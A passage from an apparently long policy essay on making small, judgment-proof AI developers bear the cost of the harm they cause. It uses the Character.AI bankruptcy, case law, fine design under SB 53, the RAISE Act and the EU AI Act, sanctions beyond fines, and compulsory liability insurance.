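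Disney's bid did not include the app. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10m for the app and its user data, and the judge made the company disclose its backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The company won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32m in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7m.

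Together the two bids are worth over $52m, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. They include $44.7m in cash, of which Disney has already paid $7.5m, so about $37m is still to come. If the company had kept losing money at its August rate until the planned closing date of 31 December, it would have lost more than $20m during the bankruptcy. The actual loss is probably lower, since most of the staff had left, but the bills the company ran up during the bankruptcy rank ahead of the injury claims.

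The sale also creates a conflict between the interests of the company's creditors and those of its users. Much of the platform's value lies in its accounts and chat histories. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) describes nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted any buyer to accept. Forty-two attorneys general later tried to block the sale, arguing that 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. The company has since agreed to exclude the accounts of users under 18. Such restrictions protect children's privacy but can lower the sale price, leaving less money for families with claims.

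As of early December 2026, the court had not approved either sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. Families who settled in January are in the best position if the company paid them promptly. A bankrupt company can often recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, but that period began in mid-July. Any settlement money the company still owed when it filed in October became an unsecured claim. Families with pending suits also have unsecured claims, and they will have to share whatever money is available for such claims with suppliers and any states that win damages. If the judge approves the sale on the terms the company has sought, these families will not be able to pursue the buyer for past harm.

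The families may have a better chance of collecting from Google and the founders, who are not bankrupt and have far more money than the company. In the Purdue Pharma case in 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy reorganisation plan cannot cancel victims' claims against anyone who is not bankrupt unless the victims consent. The families would still have to prove that Google or the founders were legally responsible. Most small developers have no founder or business partner that wealthy, so their victims could collect only from the company's assets and any insurance.

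### How firms put assets out of reach

Character.AI spent most of its money on computers and staff, so it did not necessarily lack assets on purpose. But owners who foresee liability can deliberately leave a company with little, mainly by splitting the business among several companies, borrowing against its assets, paying its money out to investors or moving assets abroad. The bankruptcy scholar LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that such arrangements were becoming so cheap and effective that the liability system might stop working.

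A parent company can put a risky product into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. The best-known example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided by New York's highest court in 1966. Carlton divided a taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. When one of the cabs ran over a pedestrian, the court refused to hold Carlton personally liable merely because the company had so little. If the invented firm's owners moved the agent into a subsidiary with $100,000, care would be worth $500 a year to them instead of $25,000. A small AI developer can do this easily because it needs no factory or fleet and the subsidiary can rent computing by the hour.

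**Secured debt.** An owner who lends money to his own firm, with a claim on its assets, is paid before the firm's victims, whereas one who buys shares is paid after them. Judges can reorder such claims if the owner has behaved unfairly, but they can rarely do this to an outside bank's loan. Che and Spier's analysis of senior debt shows why secured borrowing attracts entrepreneurs even when they don't want to harm anyone. The lender takes less risk, so it charges less interest, and the owner and lender share the saving at the victims' expense.

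**Payouts to investors.** The invented firm's owners withdraw $2m a year, so in five years they take out twice the $5m that victims would find in the firm. Creditors can recover a payout if it left the company insolvent or with too little capital for its business, or if the owners meant to cheat them. These grounds are hard to prove before an accident happens. In *Xonics Photochemical* (1988), a federal appeals court reasoned that a liability that may never arise should count as its amount multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of owing $200m would then count as $2m, so the invented firm, with its $5m, would look solvent until the accident.

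Character.AI's deal with Google illustrates a second difficulty, the time limit on challenging such deals. Bankruptcy law's own limit is two years before the filing, and the buyout took place 26 months before it. Most states' laws allow about four years, so a suit might still be possible. The plaintiff would have to show that the deal left the company insolvent or short of capital, and then overcome a federal rule that protects many payments for shares.

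A developer can make a judgment harder to collect by moving abroad. An American judgment has no force in another country until a court there recognises it, and some places, such as the Cook Islands, compete for business by making recognition difficult. A software company has little to move except its bank account and copyrights, and its customers may never notice. The owners are harder to put beyond a court's reach than their money. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a contempt order against a couple in a telemarketing case who had put their profits in a Cook Islands trust and claimed they could not bring the money back. A judge in California or London has no such power over a developer who has never lived in either place.

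LoPucki's prediction that liability would die looks exaggerated for large companies. *Corporate Judgment Proofing* (White, 1998) examined the accounts of public companies and found no general rise in their use of secured debt. Large companies have reasons to avoid judgment-proofing, since lenders and customers worry about a business that owns nothing, and managing dozens of separate companies costs money. These reasons matter less to small developers, because they already have few assets and most of their customers have no reason to examine their accounts.

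### Evidence that companies respond

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, tested whether liability leads businesses to move dangerous work into small firms. They studied harms that take years to appear, such as cancers caused by chemicals at work, because a small firm has time to earn its profits and dissolve before the claims arrive. Between 1967 and 1980, as courts were making it easier to sue over such harm, the number of small firms grew more in industries where workers were more exposed to hazardous substances. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%.

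That is a very large effect, and the study's design cannot rule out other explanations. Dangerous industries may have turned to small contractors because of cost or technology, or because safety inspectors paid less attention to small firms. The researchers counted firms and did not measure how carefully each one worked. Their result supports the claim that liability can change who does dangerous work more strongly than it supports the exact figure of 20%. It also concerns delayed harm, whereas victims of a cyberattack usually learn of it within weeks or months.

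*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) makes a cleaner comparison. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. A parent would pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or if a court had grounds to disregard the separation between the two companies. Courts in some parts of the country had applied a tougher rule to parents, while others already followed something close to the Supreme Court's, so the ruling gave new protection only to parents that had faced the tougher rule. The paper uses plants' mandatory reports to the Environmental Protection Agency to compare toxic emissions in the two groups before and after 1998.

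Emissions from subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The plants appeared to be investing less in equipment that reduces pollution, rather than producing more, which fits the theory's prediction that they would take too little care. The response also varied with how close a firm was to insolvency, as one would expect if limited assets were the cause.

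Applying this to AI takes some caution. The subsidiaries remained liable, and many could pay, so the study measured the effect of the law removing one layer of protection for victims. A developer with almost no assets and no parent company might behave worse than those plants. But pollution is a routine by-product that managers can adjust from month to month, while a serious AI accident is a rare event that a founder may not think about at all. The study shows the direction of the effect and that it is large enough to detect in real companies, but it doesn't show how much less an AI developer would spend on testing.

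### Reaching past the company

The most familiar way to make owners pay is to pierce the corporate veil. Courts do this most readily when owners have mixed the company's money with their own, ignored corporate formalities or used the company to deceive. In *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), Thompson found that judges pierced the veil in roughly 40% of about 1,600 American cases, including about half of those with a single shareholder and none that involved a publicly traded company. Owners of small developers are therefore more exposed than owners of large ones.

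The main objection to piercing is that nobody can predict the result. Judges apply a long list of factors without fixed weights, and a well-advised founder who keeps proper records may be safe however few assets the company has, as Carlton was at that stage of his case. Thompson also found that courts pierced less often for accident victims (31% of cases) than for people with contracts (42%). Deterrence requires the reverse, because accident victims, unlike business partners, could not have asked for a guarantee. A rule that courts apply this unevenly gives founders little reason to spend more on care, though it does help against outright abuse.

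A second possibility is to pay injury victims before secured lenders. In the invented firm's bankruptcy, this would raise the amount victims receive from $0.9m to $2.4m, still only 1.2% of the $200m in losses. Priority would make far more difference after a smaller accident. If the harm were $2m and the other figures stayed the same, victims would get $0.6m, or 30% of their losses, without priority and the full $2m with it. Lenders would also have a reason to ask how a borrower controls its product before they lend.

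The usual objection to paying victims before lenders is that lenders would charge more or refuse to lend, even to careful firms whose risks they cannot judge. Che and Spier add that, although priority for victims stops owners from borrowing too much, it can weaken care for a given amount of borrowing. A lender that expects to lose money after an accident demands more interest, which the firm pays in years without an accident, so the owner has less profit to protect by avoiding one. They propose letting a firm give lenders priority up to a fixed limit, with any further borrowing ranking behind victims' claims. The limit would be hard to set for a new industry, but the proposal keeps ordinary loans available and removes the gain from heavy borrowing. It does not address a developer that has no debts and hardly any assets.

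Hansmann and Kraakman went further in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). They proposed that shareholders should pay any damages a company cannot, in proportion to the shares they own. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall, regardless of what the other shareholders could afford. Hansmann and Kraakman preferred this to making every shareholder liable for the whole amount. Under that rule, the richest would pay for the rest, and shareholders would have to monitor each other's wealth. Shareholders would keep limited liability for debts to contract creditors, who can protect themselves.

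For the invented firm, the effect depends on who owns it. Suppose a founder with $1m in savings holds 60% of the shares and a rich investment fund holds 40%. If the firm's $5m went to the victims of a $200m accident, the shortfall would be $195m. The founder would owe $117m but could pay only $1m, while the fund would owe $78m and could pay it all. Together with its share of the firm's assets, the fund would have $80m at stake, so the precaution would be worth $400,000 a year to the fund alone. The fund would insist on it, even if it had to pay the full $300,000 itself. But if the founder owned all the shares, he would have only $6m at stake, and the firm would still skip the precaution.

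Critics have focused on whether victims could collect. Grundfest argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that shares in dangerous companies would move to people who had no assets or were beyond the reach of American courts, while rich investors found other ways to share in the profits. For example, a fund might lend to a developer in return for payments that rise with the developer's revenue. Hansmann and Kraakman thought such evasion manageable. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and Weinstein's *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California* (2003) found no sign that share prices moved when the state abandoned the rule. This suggests investors could tolerate the rule, but also that they may not have expected to pay much under it.

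Shareholders who expect claims can also sell their shares before anyone sues. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore wanted liability to fall on whoever held the shares when claims were filed or, if earlier, when managers first learned that claims were likely. Character.AI's investors sold out in August 2024, about six months after Sewell Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued. They would have owed nothing under a rule based only on the date of the lawsuit. Whether they owed anything under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would depend on what the company's managers knew when the investors sold, which a court might take years to establish.

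## Setting fines for firms that cannot pay for the harm

A firm that escapes responsibility for some of its accidents will pay too little overall unless it pays extra for the others. Let h be the harm an accident does and q the probability that a court or regulator holds the firm responsible for it. If the firm then pays F, its expected payment per accident is qF, which equals the harm when

F = h/q.

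If the hypothetical firm causes $200m of harm and has a 50% chance of being held liable, it should pay $400m when it is. Damages to victims count towards that total, so if victims win $200m, the fine need only be $200m.

Strictly, the fine should also cover the cost of imposing it. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, imagine a polluter who does $10,000 of harm. The authorities have a 50% chance of detecting him, and fining him costs them $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000. The polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which covers the harm and the $1,500 that the authorities expect to spend on fining him.

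### Why a fine after the accident changes nothing

The invented firm has only $5m, so damages for the $200m accident would take everything it has. A harm-based fine, which a regulator imposes only after harm has occurred, therefore has no effect on the firm's decisions about that accident. The owners lose the same $5m whether the fine on top of damages is zero or $400m. If they have a 50% chance of escaping responsibility, their expected loss from taking no care is $25,000 a year, and no harm-based fine can raise it.

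Harm-based fines work on a poor firm when the harm is small. A firm cannot pay more in damages and fines than its assets are worth, so the formula holds only for harm of up to q times those assets, or $2.5m for the hypothetical firm. If that firm leaked customer records and caused $2m of harm, $2m in damages and a $2m fine would give it the right incentive and leave it solvent.

For larger accidents, a fine may reduce the victims' compensation. American liquidations avoid this by paying ordinary claims before fines. If the two ranked equally, a $200m fine would roughly halve what the victims of a $200m accident could collect.

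### Fining the missing precaution

A conduct-based fine punishes a firm for breaking a safety rule, whether or not harm follows. It can be far smaller than the harm, because it only has to outweigh what the firm saves by breaking the rule. The firm is also still solvent when it has to pay the fine.

Suppose a rule requires the invented firm's $300,000 precaution. Skipping it saves $300,000 a year but raises the firm's expected liability by $25,000, assuming again that the firm always pays what it can after an accident. The net saving is $275,000. If r is the chance that inspectors catch the breach in a given year, the fine deters when

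rF ≥ $275,000.

A $1m fine is enough if inspectors catch at least 27.5% of breaches. The firm could pay it out of six months' earnings.

Becker's theory suggests that governments can save money by employing few inspectors and imposing very large fines, but a firm's assets limit how much it can pay. The invented firm can lose no more than $5m, so even if a fine took everything, inspectors would have to catch about 5.5% of breaches to deter it. If the law capped the fine at $1m, they would have to catch five times as many for the same deterrence.

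Fines can still deter much smaller firms than liability can. Under strict liability, a firm needs at least $60m to lose before it has reason to take this precaution. If a regulator could take everything a firm owned for a breach, and caught 27.5% of breaches, a firm with only about $1.1m would comply. To deter firms with less than that, the regulator must catch more breaches, and it cannot deter a firm with less than about $300,000 even if it catches every breach.

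A conduct-based fine does not correct a firm's decision about whether to operate. Once the firm complies, it pays $300,000 for care and expects to pay $25,000 in damages, so it will operate for any gain above $325,000. Society benefits only if the gain exceeds $1.3m. Closing the gap would require an annual charge of $975,000 on the remaining risk, payable even in years without an accident.

### What the inspectors must be able to see

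All of this depends on the government knowing which precaution to require. If the rule demanded $300,000 of testing a year that left the risk at 1%, the firm would comply and society would lose the money for nothing. A harm-based penalty leaves the choice of precaution to the firm, which usually knows its product better than a regulator does. That is an advantage with a technology that changes every few months, but it helps little if the firm has no reason to choose well.

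Inspectors must also be able to tell whether the firm took the precaution. In his 2005 model, Shavell excludes safety regulation by assuming that the state cannot observe care. That assumption is only partly right for the invented firm. An inspector can read the agent's permissions and test whether it can exceed them, but it is harder to establish whether the person hired to monitor the agent was attentive.

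If inspectors spot every breach at the firms they visit, they must visit 275 of every 1,000 developers each year to catch 27.5% of breaches. If they miss half, they must visit 550. They could make fewer visits if the law let them fine a firm for each year of a breach. The invented firm would save $1.1m by not taking care for four years, but a visit in the fourth year could lead to a $4m fine. Fining firms for past years would require them to keep logs that inspectors trust.

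False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply, because a careful firm may be fined anyway. If inspectors wrongly fined 10% of careful firms each year, they would have to catch 37.5% of careless ones for a $1m fine to deter carelessness.

### The fines in American and European law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, while the EU AI Act covers a wide range of AI products as well as models. The fines in all three laws are conduct-based. The figures below come from the legal texts, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

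| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct punished | Firms covered | Small fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | Failing to publish or report what the Act requires, making misleading statements, or not following one's own safety framework | Those that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500m | Below the threshold |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Much the same as SB 53 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Below the threshold |
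| EU AI Act, general fines | The higher of €35m or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15m or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5m or 1% for misleading the authorities | Breaking the Act's rules; the amount may reflect the damage done | Companies that supply or use AI systems, with no minimum size | Covered, but with the ceiling below |
| EU AI Act, small companies | The lower figure of each pair | As above | Small and medium-sized companies; slightly larger ones too, except for banned practices | Covered |
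| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The higher of €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover | Breaking the rules for such models, intentionally or negligently | Providers of general-purpose models, with no minimum size | Covered only if its changes make it a model's provider |

The two American laws exclude small fine-tuners by both revenue and computing power. Their definition of a frontier model counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, but a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A $2,000 fine-tuning job uses far fewer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York law does not cover companies that only build on others' models.

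A company that trains a frontier model but has revenue of $500m or less must still publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about serious incidents. But the main penalty sections of both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the company does not face those fines if it fails to meet these duties.

California's legislature deliberately left small firms out of SB 53. It said in the bill's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that their models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions.

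Legislators also reduced the fines before passing these laws. A California Assembly committee document shows that the maximum in SB 53 had been $10m. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The 2026 amendment then defined large developers by revenue instead of computing, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

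SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have based fines on a model's computing cost. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes penalties of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. That formula makes sense for a laboratory that spends $100m on training, but it would produce a fine of at most $200 for a first violation if applied to a $2,000 fine-tuning job.

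Both state laws also leave the choice of precautions largely to the developer, which writes its own safety framework and pays a fine if it does not follow it. Legislators therefore do not have to identify the right precautions themselves. But if they extended this approach to judgment-proof firms, those firms would have a strong incentive to promise as little as possible. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require regulators to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028, but again only for large developers.

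### How the European ceiling affects a small firm

The AI Act's lower ceiling can make a fine too small to deter, even if inspectors catch every breach. The invented firm earns $2m a year after running costs, so suppose its turnover is $4m. The maximum fine for most breaches would be 3% of that, or $120,000, but skipping the precaution saves the firm $275,000. Its turnover would have to exceed about $9m for the maximum fine to outweigh the saving, or about $33m if inspectors caught only 27.5% of breaches.

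Without the reduction for small companies, the ceiling would be €15m, which is more than the firm owns. The firm would also face the €15m ceiling if its changes to the base model made it the provider of a general-purpose model, because fines for those providers have no such reduction.

Rules besides the ceiling make penalties more lenient. Member states must consider small companies' "economic viability" when they impose penalties, and authorities must take a company's size into account. Authorities may also consider the losses a company avoided by breaking the rules, so they could start from the $275,000 saving, but the ceiling still applies.

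For now, the invented firm may have no relevant duty under the Act. The Act's main safety requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed these requirements to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A general tool for repairing software would probably not count as high-risk unless the firm sold it for one of the listed purposes. If so, the firm would face no fine under either the American laws or the European one for skipping its precaution.

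### Federal attempts to override state laws

A federal law could displace both state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. So far, the pressure has come mainly from the president. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal broadband money conditional on states' restraint in regulating AI (The Next Web, 2026). Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* points out that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. To do that, the federal government needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

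The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the task force won its first challenge in April, in a case xAI had brought against Colorado's AI law. By June, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission had missed their deadlines for supporting steps.

A June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December.

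Pre-emption would do little harm to victims of small developers today, since neither state law covers those firms. It could matter later by preventing California from passing the further legislation anticipated in its findings. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That policy is more plausible for a company worth billions than for one with $5m.

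### Should small firms pay less?

Trade groups argue that rules designed for large companies are too heavy for small ones. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband welcomed the EU's amendments as correcting disproportionate burdens on start-ups and cited the European Commission's estimate of up to €5bn in savings by 2029. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT supported extending some concessions to firms with up to 750 employees, because a growing company may pass the old size limit long before it can afford a large compliance department.

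These groups speak for the firms that would save money, but their argument has some merit. A $100,000 legal bill is 5% of the invented firm's yearly earnings but trivial for a company with $500m in revenue. A €15m fine for a late document would close the firm, leaving its staff without work and its customers without a product, when a much smaller fine would have been enough to get the document. Heavy penalties may also discourage careful people from starting companies that could compete with the large laboratories.

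A small firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do with a capable model. The fine needed to make the firm take care depends on the cost of the precaution and the chance of getting caught, not on its size. The invented firm needs a fine because it has only $5m in assets. With $200m, liability alone would make the precaution worth $1m a year to it, and it would need no fine. Exempting small firms from fines, or tying their fines to turnover, removes or reduces the penalty for the firms that liability deters least.

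Regulators could accept much of the trade groups' case without setting a low cap on every fine. They could keep fines for paperwork small and give new firms time to correct mistakes, while setting the maximum fine for skipping an important precaution at several times what the firm saved. The hypothetical firm would survive a $1m fine, particularly if it could pay in instalments. The argument for leniency is strongest when regulators are unsure that the precaution works, because the fine may then punish a sensible decision.

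### Sanctions that do not depend on assets

No fine will deter a subsidiary that holds $100,000 from skipping a $300,000 precaution, so the government has to threaten something other than the subsidiary's money.

**Injunctions.** A court can order a firm to install a precaution or stop selling its product until it does. Suspending the invented firm's agent for six months would cost the owners $1m in earnings, as much as the fine discussed above, and the threat works even if the firm has no cash. On these figures, the suspension also costs society little, because the careless firm's $2m gain is no larger than the expected harm. Loss of a licence works similarly. Injunctions come too late if nobody discovers the danger before the accident, and they cannot retrieve model weights the firm has already published.

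The original RAISE Act let New York's attorney general seek court orders to stop violations, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The amended section on violations mentions only civil penalties, although the attorney general has a separate general power to seek orders against persistently illegal business conduct. European authorities can restrict or recall AI products that break the rules, which may threaten a small developer much more than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

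A founder who loses one company can start another with the same open-weight model unless he is banned from managing any company. British courts can disqualify unfit directors for two to 15 years. The threat of a ban deters a founder with a promising career more than one who plans to leave the industry. A banned founder can also have a friend or relative act as director in his place, so the authorities have to check who really runs the new company.

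Making founders personally liable for fines lets a regulator collect money they have already taken out of the company. The invented firm's owners withdraw $2m a year, so they may be able to pay a fine that the company could not. Britain adopted this remedy against firms that make nuisance calls, some of which closed to avoid their fines and reopened under new names. The government said in 2018 that the regulator had collected little more than half of the fines it had imposed for such calls since 2010. Since December 2018, the regulator has been able to fine directors personally up to £500,000.

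Making founders personally liable for the harm itself deters much less, because a founder's $1m in savings would cover only 0.5% of $200m in damage. A regulator can make better use of that $1m as security for a conduct-based fine.

Prison can deter a founder who has no money, but Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) that governments should fine offenders as much as they can pay before adding prison. A fine only transfers money, whereas prison uses up resources and the prisoner's time. Prison is worth adding only if the harm it prevents outweighs these losses. Shavell's *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) found the case for prison and other nonmonetary sanctions stronger when offenders have few assets, are likely to escape punishment or gain a great deal from the offence, and when the expected harm is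 large.

Whether the threat of prison is worthwhile depends on how many people it deters, because society pays for prison only when the threat fails. Imagine 100 firms like the invented one, none of which takes care at present. Each firm that starts to take care benefits society by $0.7m a year. Suppose inspectors catch 27.5% of the others, and each prison sentence costs society $1m, including the founder's lost work and suffering. The threat is worthwhile only if it persuades at least 29 of the 100 firms to take care. If it persuaded 90, society would gain $63m and spend less than $3m on prison, whereas if it persuaded only 10, society would gain $7m and spend about $25m.

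Criminal courts usually require proof that the defendant knew what he was doing, which a founder who never thought about the risk can deny. American law makes some exceptions. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation. Extending such offences to AI would make it easier to convict careless founders, but courts would also be more likely to convict careful ones by mistake, and a wrongful prison sentence does far more damage than a wrongful fine. One way to reduce that risk is to begin with an order that names the missing precaution and prosecute only founders who knowingly disobey it.

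## Requiring liability insurance

A law that requires liability insurance makes a firm pay for its risk in advance through a yearly premium, whereas fines and prison sentences come only after a breach or an accident. The invented firm could never pay a $200m claim, but insurance against one would cost it $1m to $2m a year, which is heavy but conceivable for a business that earns $2m. Compulsory insurance is one kind of financial responsibility requirement, a rule that a firm must hold assets, insurance or a bond of a stated amount before it may operate.

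After an accident, an insured firm can still lose only what it owns, but an insurer with far more money bears losses beyond that. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. Uninsured, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points would save him $100 on average without insurance, but with insurance it can take $500 off his premium. The insurer will give him that discount only if it can tell whether he has taken the precaution.

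### If the insurer can see care

Shavell's 2005 paper studies a rule under which a firm's liability cover plus its assets after paying the premium must reach a required amount. A firm with too few assets buys just enough cover to comply. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and charges a fair premium that reflects it, the firm takes as much care as it would if it owned the required amount. It minimises x + p(x)z, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident and z the required amount.

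Under strict liability, the invented firm would need $60m at stake for care to be worthwhile, so a requirement of $60m is enough. It would buy about $55m of cover to add to its own $5m. The costs in the table include care, a fair premium and the firm's expected loss of its own money.

| Required assets plus cover | Can the insurer see care? | Yearly cost if careful | Yearly cost if careless | Result |
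|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No insurer | $325,000 | $50,000 | No care |
| $60m | Yes | $600,000 | $600,000 | Care just worthwhile |
| $200m | Yes | $1.3m | $2m | Care, with $0.7m of gain left |
| $60m | No | $875,000 | $600,000 | No care |
| $200m | No | $2.275m | $2m | No care, and no gain left |

The $60m requirement leads the firm to take the right amount of care, but the firm may still operate when it shouldn't. It would operate for any yearly gain above $0.6m, although its business benefits society only if the gain exceeds $1.3m. If the requirement is $200m and the insurer can observe the firm's care, the firm's yearly cost equals the $1.3m that its business costs society, so it makes the right decisions about both care and whether to operate.

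A low requirement also gives the firm no reason to limit the size of an accident. Suppose again that the firm could spend $300,000 a year, this time to halve the damage from $200m to $100m without making an accident any less likely. Under a $60m requirement, the insurer would pay out the whole policy in either case, so it would offer no discount. The requirement must reach $130m before the discount covers the $300,000. A regulator that wants developers to install spending limits and emergency stops, as well as test their products, needs to set the higher requirement.

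Shavell shows that the required cover should never exceed the harm, because the firm would then take too much care. It may need to be lower if some people who ought to take part in an activity could not afford the premium for full cover. He considers this less of a problem for businesses, which can borrow against their future profits, and concludes that full cover is desirable for them if insurers can observe care. The invented firm already earns enough to pay the premium, but a start-up with no revenue may not find a lender, so requiring full cover would stop some useful firms from opening.

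His case for requiring insurance applies to harm to strangers. When the victims are informed customers, a mandate tends to do more harm than good. Buyers of AI legal advice cannot judge the risk, which is why Amir and colleagues favour insurance for that industry. They propose premiums based on how accurate a service proves to be, and fixed compensation procedures that spare users a lawsuit. The invented firm's insurer might wait a century for one claim, but an insurer of legal advice services could learn the risk quickly, because a service that handles thousands of similar cases makes enough mistakes to show how often they occur.

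### If the insurer cannot see care

If firms will choose to be careless, an insurer that cannot observe care must charge them all the premium for a careless firm. The invented firm would choose carelessness because care would earn no discount. Under a $200m requirement, it therefore pays $1.95m in premiums and expects to lose another $50,000, which uses up its $2m gain. If it gained slightly more, it would keep operating carelessly. Society loses the $0.7m surplus that the firm would have produced by operating carefully.

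Insurance can also lead people to take less care. The usual reason is moral hazard, the weaker motive to take care when someone else bears the losses. Someone who has $200,000, faces a $100,000 liability and buys $80,000 of cover has only $20,000 of his own at risk. Shavell points out that moral hazard does not apply to a person whom the accident would bankrupt even with insurance, but that paying the premium can still weaken his motive. If the same person might owe $1m, he would lose everything with or without $500,000 of cover. But after paying a $30,000 premium he has only $170,000 left to lose, so he takes less care than he would have taken uninsured.

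Moral hazard hardly matters for the invented firm, which already took no care. It does more harm among firms that liability keeps careful. A firm with $80m and the same risks would take the precaution voluntarily. If it had to buy $200m of cover from an insurer that could not observe its care, its own assets would no longer be at risk and it would stop taking the precaution. If it could count its own assets towards the $200m, it would buy only about $120m of cover, keep most of its $80m at risk and remain careful.

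Compulsory insurance can improve decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity even when insurers cannot observe how much care anyone takes. In one of Shavell's examples, everyone who takes part has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, whatever care they take. Two-thirds of them gain $5 from the activity and the rest gain $15. Compulsory cover of $100 costs $10, which equals the expected harm, so only those who gain $15 continue, provided they can pay the premium. Shavell also found that requiring firms to hold assets of their own could work better than requiring insurance where care matters more.

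Shavell takes insurers' ability to observe care as given, but a firm can pay for an inspection to prove its care. A high insurance requirement creates a demand for inspection that a low one does not. Under the $200m requirement, the invented firm would save $700,000 a year if it could prove that it was careful, so it would pay $200,000 for an outside audit. Under the $60m requirement, proof would save it nothing, because its costs would be $600,000 either way.

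Requiring insurance does not work without liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told a group advising California on AI policy. This is because an insurer bases its premium on what it expects courts to make the firm pay. If victims could prove their case after only half of accidents, the insurance requirement needed to make the hypothetical firm take care would double to $120m.

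### Evidence from fuel tanks and cars

Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States, many of whom run petrol stations, must show that they can pay for leaks. Some states let them rely on a state fund, financed by a charge on fuel that was the same for new and rusting tanks. Michigan's fund became insolvent in 1995, and owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks more likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses 14 years of records from individual sites to compare how leaks changed in Michigan after the switch with how they changed in neighbouring states that kept their funds.

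The switch to private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%, mainly because owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed. In Michigan alone, it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400m in clean-up costs and environmental harm.

This is the best evidence that an insurer's prices can change what small businesses do. But the study compared cover priced by risk with cover that was not, so it does not show what would have happened if the owners had been uninsured. Tanks are also unusually easy to insure. An insurer can look up a tank's age and material, which change slowly, and can learn from its claims because leaks are common and fairly cheap (about $130,000 each on the study's figures). An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its model several times during one policy.

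Insurance can increase harm when insurers see less of what their customers do. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that wider insurance led to more road deaths in American states between 1970 and 1998. Insurers at that time knew a driver's age and record but not how he drove from day to day. Trout cites a more recent study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and who became 30% safer while monitored. Those drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less. Even so, the results for tanks and cars fit Shavell's predictions.

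### The market in 2026

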